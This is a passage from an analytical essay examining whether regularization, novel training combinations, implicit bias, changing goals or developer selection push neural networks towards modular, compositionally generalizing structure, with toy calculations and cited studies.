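3. This reward outweighs the other forces that act on the weights.

The first premise has the most support, but mainly for modules that match the task. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* argues strongly for such modules, but it describes using a task's modularity during training as an unsolved problem.

The forum post tries to support the premise more generally by citing several common training methods that make networks both more modular and better at generalizing. These include penalties on large weights, pruning (which removes the least important weights), and dropout (which switches off random neurons during training). The post concludes that these methods work because they increase modularity.

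However, the methods could have both effects without one causing the other. *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations* reports that common regularization methods all lower the intrinsic dimension of the last layer's activity in image classifiers, and that this strongly affects generalization. But a low-dimensional code doesn't have to be modular. Three neurons can represent three factors by each encoding one factor or by each mixing all three, and the dimension is three in both cases.

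Pruning's effect on generalization is also hard to explain. The traditional explanation is that smaller models generalize better, but Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* that this conflicts with the finding that very large models often generalize better still. They look for an explanation in how pruning affects training and regularization, and neither effect requires modules.

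Whether a weight penalty favours decomposable networks can depend on the type of penalty. Suppose a linear network with two hidden neurons has to copy two inputs to two outputs. It can give each input its own neuron, using four weights of 1 and four of 0, or mix the inputs equally in both neurons and separate them again afterwards, using eight weights of about 0.71 or −0.71. The squared weights add up to 4 either way, so a penalty on squares favours neither. The absolute values add up to 4 for the separate version and 5.66 for the mixed one, so a penalty on absolute values favours separate neurons. Nonlinear neurons change the calculation, but an ordinary penalty on squares also failed to produce modules in the experiments with noise-motivated regularization.

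The measurements behind the post's claim are uncertain too. According to *Selection Theorems*, when Daniel Filan and his colleagues retested trained networks with a different measure of modularity, they found no more modularity than chance would produce.

The argument that dropout encourages modularity starts from redundancy. If each neuron fails 30% of the time, a job that any of three neurons can do fails only 2.7% of the time. The post argues that redundant systems have to be modular. But the three neurons could also take part in other jobs, so a network could be redundant without having separate parts. In a reply, the post's author accepts that dropout might make networks less modular, because connecting each neuron to more of the neurons before it could also protect against failures.

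### What the training loss can detect

The second premise is easier to test with numbers. In the toy problem with 16 parts and three parts per task, 420 of the 560 combinations are available for training. Suppose one network has learned the parts and the rule for adding them, while another memorizes combinations, so it gets each one wrong the first time and right from then on.

Once both networks have been trained on all 420 training combinations, only the 140 held-out ones could reveal a difference between them. Training never draws those, so they don't contribute to the loss or cause gradient descent to change either network.

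Earlier in training, the networks do differ. A combination that comes up for the first time is a small test of generalization, because the network has to answer before it can learn from the example. If training draws combinations at random from N possibilities, the chance that the next one is new after n draws is

(1 − 1/N)ⁿ

The table applies this formula to three families of tasks. The first uses the 420 training combinations of the toy problem, and the other two use every possible combination.

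| Family | Combinations | After 420 draws | After 2,000 | After 10,000 | After 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 parts, 3 at a time | 420 | 37% | 0.9% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 32 parts, 3 at a time | 4,960 | 92% | 67% | 13% | about 0 |
| 64 parts, 5 at a time | 7,624,512 | 99.99% | 99.97% | 99.9% | 88% |

In the smallest family, the memorizing network is at a disadvantage only for the first couple of thousand draws, and it would make 420 errors over a million draws. In the largest family, it would be wrong on about 94% of them. The pressure to generalize therefore depends on how large the family is compared with the length of training. Language models are probably closer to the last row, since most long passages in ordinary text occur only once.

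The lookup-table experiments of Pruthi and colleagues fit this pattern. Their longest training set had only 576 sequences, which the transformers apparently memorized. Using 12 tables instead of six would allow 665,280 sequences of six different tables. If the pressure from new combinations is what matters, a transformer trained on most of these should be much more likely to learn the separate tables.

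Gradient descent trains only one network and never compares it with another, so a high loss on new combinations still does not make it choose the network that decomposes. The new draws act less directly, through the number of useful updates that weights receive. In the family with 420 combinations, each part appears in about 79 of them, so weights that store a part receive about 79 times as many useful updates as weights that store one combination. In the largest family, the ratio is 595,665 to one. Weights that serve many combinations should therefore grow much faster, provided that the updates from different combinations agree.

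Training on new draws also favours any method that works on new combinations, including blending the answers to similar combinations. In the largest family, every combination has 295 neighbours that share four of its five parts. About 36 of them have appeared after a million draws, so blending could give a fair approximation even if the network hasn't learned the separate parts.

Another limit remains no matter how much data comes from the same source. Suppose the largest family leaves out all 37,820 combinations that contain both part 1 and part 2. A network that adds the parts correctly except when those two appear together would have exactly the same training loss as one that always adds them correctly. The swapped weights in the earlier four-part example were undetectable for the same reason.

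### A theorem about what tests can force

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a related result for agents that act under uncertainty. The agent keeps some summary of its history of observations in memory and bets on whether an event will happen after a given series of actions. Regret is the share of the best possible success rate that the agent loses.

Suppose an event has a 75% chance after one history and a 25% chance after another. The best agent bets for the event in the first case and against it in the second, and is right 75% of the time. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the histories has to bet the same way in both, so it is right 75% of the time in one and 25% in the other. Its regret, measured as a fraction of the best agent's success rate, is 0 in one case and 2/3 in the other, or 1/3 on average. An agent with low average regret therefore can't confuse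 many such pairs.

One corollary is about modularity. If the tests fall into separate blocks, each with its own kind of question, low overall regret limits the confusion in every block:

confusion in block i ≤ 2δ / (pᵢ · c)

Here δ is the average regret, pᵢ is the share of tests from block i, and c depends on how clear-cut the bets are, with c = 2/3 for chances of 75% and 25%. Confusion is the probability that a random pair of histories and a random test from the block expose a distinction missing from the agent's memory.

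With a regret of 0.01, a block that makes up half of the tests has a confusion of at most 6%. For a block that makes up 3% of the tests, the limit is 100%, so any amount of confusion is possible. Low regret therefore requires little of the agent's memory on rare tasks. Nayebi acknowledges that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent will make distinctions its goals never test.

The corollary concerns which distinctions the memory has to preserve, which Nayebi calls informational modularity. A memory that mixes all the blocks together would satisfy it as long as no distinction is lost. The theorem also describes agents that already have low regret, so it does not show whether gradient descent would produce one.

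### Bias towards simple solutions

New combinations can put pressure on training only until the network has seen them all, but implicit bias can still favour one of two networks that fit the training data equally well. In the example that leaves out 37,820 combinations, one network has an exception for parts 1 and 2. The exception needs extra weights, so a bias towards small solutions would favour the network without it.

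Redhardt and colleagues suggest that such a bias explains why their perceptrons recombined parts, but Do and colleagues' results on wider networks suggest otherwise.

The bias towards small solutions also need not favour separate parts. Size may mean the total squared weight, the number of active neurons or something harder to describe. As in the copying example, a mixed solution can be exactly as small as a separate one. The bias may therefore keep a network from memorizing while leaving its parts spread over all the neurons.

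*Selection Theorems* considers a different kind of simplicity, the breadth of a solution. A solution is broad if small changes to its weights hardly raise the loss. Training takes noisy steps, so it may be more likely to end in a broad region than a narrow one. The paper argues that a module passes only a small summary of its work to the rest of the network, so its internal weights can change in many ways without affecting anything else. The team's first experiments with small networks seemed to support the idea.

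Readers of the series reasonably objected that a network without modules can also change internally in many ways without affecting its output. Dividing it into two modules adds a requirement, because the summary passed between them must also stay the same. By this reasoning, modular solutions should be narrower. The team accepted that the simple version of the argument was incomplete and suggested that broad solutions are instead linked to discarding unneeded information. That would favour compact codes, but the modules would still need a separate explanation.

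### Tasks that change during training

Training can also reward adaptability directly if the task keeps changing. In a 2005 experiment by Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon, small networks evolved to recognize patterns on the left and right of an artificial retina. Every 20 generations, the goal switched between detecting patterns on both sides and detecting a pattern on either side. They reported that the networks became modular, with one module for each side.

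The forum team's explanation is that a modular network can have a smaller space to search when its goal changes. They call a change of goal modular if two networks, one good at each goal, can be identical except in one module. If that module contains a tenth of the parameters, adapting to the new goal means searching a space with a tenth as many dimensions. A network without such modules might have to change nearly all its parameters.

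One reader noticed a flaw in this definition. In a large network, 10% of the parameters may be enough to do the whole task. Two networks could then differ only in those parameters and share the other 90%, which do nothing, so almost any change of goal would count as modular.

The team also failed to reproduce the retina result. Their networks stayed non-modular under many settings, although the team had simplified some details of the original method. They suspect that switching between the same two goals selects for networks tuned to that one switch. This is the small-family problem again, since neither goal is new after the first switch. They propose drawing from a large set of goals that share sub-tasks, so that no goal repeats.

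Another reader tried something similar with gradient descent. The network had to predict ax + by from two handwritten digits, x and y, while a and b changed during training. The reader then replaced one digit and measured how much the network's internal activity changed, since a modular network should keep the activity for the other digit. The change was about 0.55 with varying goals and 0.68 with a fixed sum. The difference is modest and comes from about four runs of each kind. The reader was also dissatisfied with the measure, and some networks with varying goals failed to learn the task at all.

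Meta-learning trains a network on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to the next one. This could select weights that are useful for a whole family of tasks. BounceGrad and the hypernetworks of Schug and colleagues both found such weights, but their designers had already supplied modules and a rule for combining them. Networks trained with MAML and ANIL, which were also trained to adapt but had no modules, did poorly even on the training tasks.

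### Developers who choose between models

A third possibility is selection by developers, who train several networks, test them on held-out data and keep the best. They also copy designs and training methods that worked well for others. Unlike gradient descent, this selection compares rival networks, and it can reward success on combinations that were not in the training data.

Which network gets chosen for its generalization depends on the test. A developer who tested only on a random sample of SCAN commands would have had good reason to choose Lake and Baroni's best overall configuration, which failed almost completely on new commands with "jump". Mason and colleagues had a similar problem when they used accuracy on familiar kinds of damage to choose where to insert modules.

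Choosing among candidates also can't produce an ability that none of them has. None of Lake and Baroni's 180 configurations handled new "jump" commands, and adding a few combined "jump" commands to the training data helped far more than choosing among the configurations.

Choosing the best of several networks that differ only in their random starts usually brings a small gain. The full SyncNet averaged 72.9% on new pairs when each character had one partner in training, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points between runs. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 runs would score about 76.8% on average and the best of 100 about 78.2%. Giving each character a second partner in training raised the average to 81.1%, a larger gain than choosing the best of 100 runs would bring.

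The effect could still build up over many years, because developers keep successful designs and start from them the next time. Picking one of 20 candidates provides at most 4.3 bits of information, but ten rounds could provide up to 43 bits. That is enough to settle a few dozen yes-or-no design decisions, such as whether to use dropout or separate modules, but far too little to set the weights of a large network.

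There is little direct evidence that developers have selected decomposable networks because they generalize better. *Regularization Causes Modularity Causes Generalization* observes that natural selection and machine-learning researchers both arrived at networks with costly connections, and that these networks generalize well. The comparison is suggestive, but it concerns weight penalties, which may have other benefits. Mixture-of-experts layers are the most visible modular design in current language models, but they also save computation, so their popularity doesn't show that developers value them for generalization.

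### Forces in the other direction

Even if training rewards generalization, the third premise requires that reward to outweigh every other pressure. The forum post itself quotes a textbook on biological circuits that describes an opposing pressure. According to the textbook, a system usually has many possible connections that would break its modularity and improve its performance, so a modular system quickly loses its modules if its goal stays the same.

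In 2013, Jeff Clune and colleagues used the retina task to compare networks evolved with and without a penalty on connections. According to the summary in *Selection Theorems*, the networks evolved with the penalty were more modular and performed better after a limited number of generations, but the best networks overall evolved without it. A modular network can therefore be easier to find without being the best solution to the training task. If the search runs long enough, selection for performance alone may favour a less modular one.

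Implicit bias can also work against decomposition. The dense linear networks of Jarvis and colleagues take part of each answer from the objects' tags even after training on every object. This is good evidence that gradient descent does not always prefer the systematic solution. It is weaker evidence about the pressure from new combinations, because these networks had only eight objects to learn and soon had seen them all.

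A more serious difficulty is that trained modules performed worse than the oracle in the experiments of Mittal and colleagues. In their sequence tasks with 32 rules, nearly every training sequence was new, so the loss measured performance on new sequences throughout training. Training still didn't find the oracle's better assignment.

A module that handled two rules could still do well, so the gain from full specialization was probably too small or too hard to reach in small steps. Evolution and developers can sometimes escape this problem by trying a very different design, but gradient descent is mostly limited to improving the existing network.

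### Generalizing without separable parts

A network can do well on new combinations without separable parts, although the selection argument also assumes that it needs them. For example, suppose two neurons represent an object's colour and shape. Colour adds (1, 1) for red and (−1, −1) for blue, and shape adds (1, −1) for a square and (−1, 1) for a circle.

| Object | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
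| Red square | 2 | 0 |
| Red circle | 0 | 2 |
| Blue square | 0 | −2 |
| Blue circle | −2 | 0 |

The sum of the two neurons gives the colour and the difference gives the shape, in every combination. But neither neuron is specific to colour or shape. Switching off neuron 1 turns the red square into (0, 0), and the network loses both properties. The usual test for modules is to delete a part and see whether the network loses one specific ability. This network has no modules by that test, but it generalizes perfectly.

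This code has the form that Uselis and colleagues proved necessary in their setting, a sum of one component per concept, with different concepts in perpendicular directions. They also proved that a linear classifier needs at least as many dimensions as there are concepts, however many values each concept has. The proof restricts the geometry of the code, but each direction can combine any mixture of neurons.

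Their measurements suggest that pretrained image models have partly developed this structure. Sums of one component per concept accounted for 40% to 60% of the variation in the relevant part of the models' codes, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. On a scale where 0 means perpendicular, the average similarity between directions for different concepts was about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. They then trained classifiers on 10% of the combinations and tested them on unseen ones. Models with more additive structure did better on all three datasets.

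These results fit the idea that training on varied data favours codes that recombine well. They don't show that success on new combinations caused the structure, because better training could improve both the code and the classifiers. The theory also assumes that the code is fixed and only the classifier is retrained on different combinations, whereas a real model learns its code once, from a single dataset.

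Biologists have had a similar debate about whether modularity itself helps organisms adapt. Altenberg (2005) argues that the evolutionary advantages attributed to modularity come from a kind of alignment in how organisms can vary, not from modularity as such. If this carries over to neural networks, dividing a network into parts would help only when the division follows the ways in which tasks actually change, and a network without modules could also have the right alignment.

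*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) seems to suggest the opposite. It proves that a network is guaranteed to succeed on new combinations if and only if it has an aligned structure and an internal representation that is unambiguous and as small as possible. The proof has been checked with Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs step by step.

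The guarantee is a stronger requirement than a good score on a particular test. In the paper's example, an input has three positions that are each 0 or 1, and training includes all eight combinations except 100 and 110. Whenever the first position is 1 in training, the last is also 1, so a network could mix up the two and still fit all six training examples. A network that meets the condition can't make this mistake. But both networks have the same loss on those six examples, so something else has to lead training to the right one.
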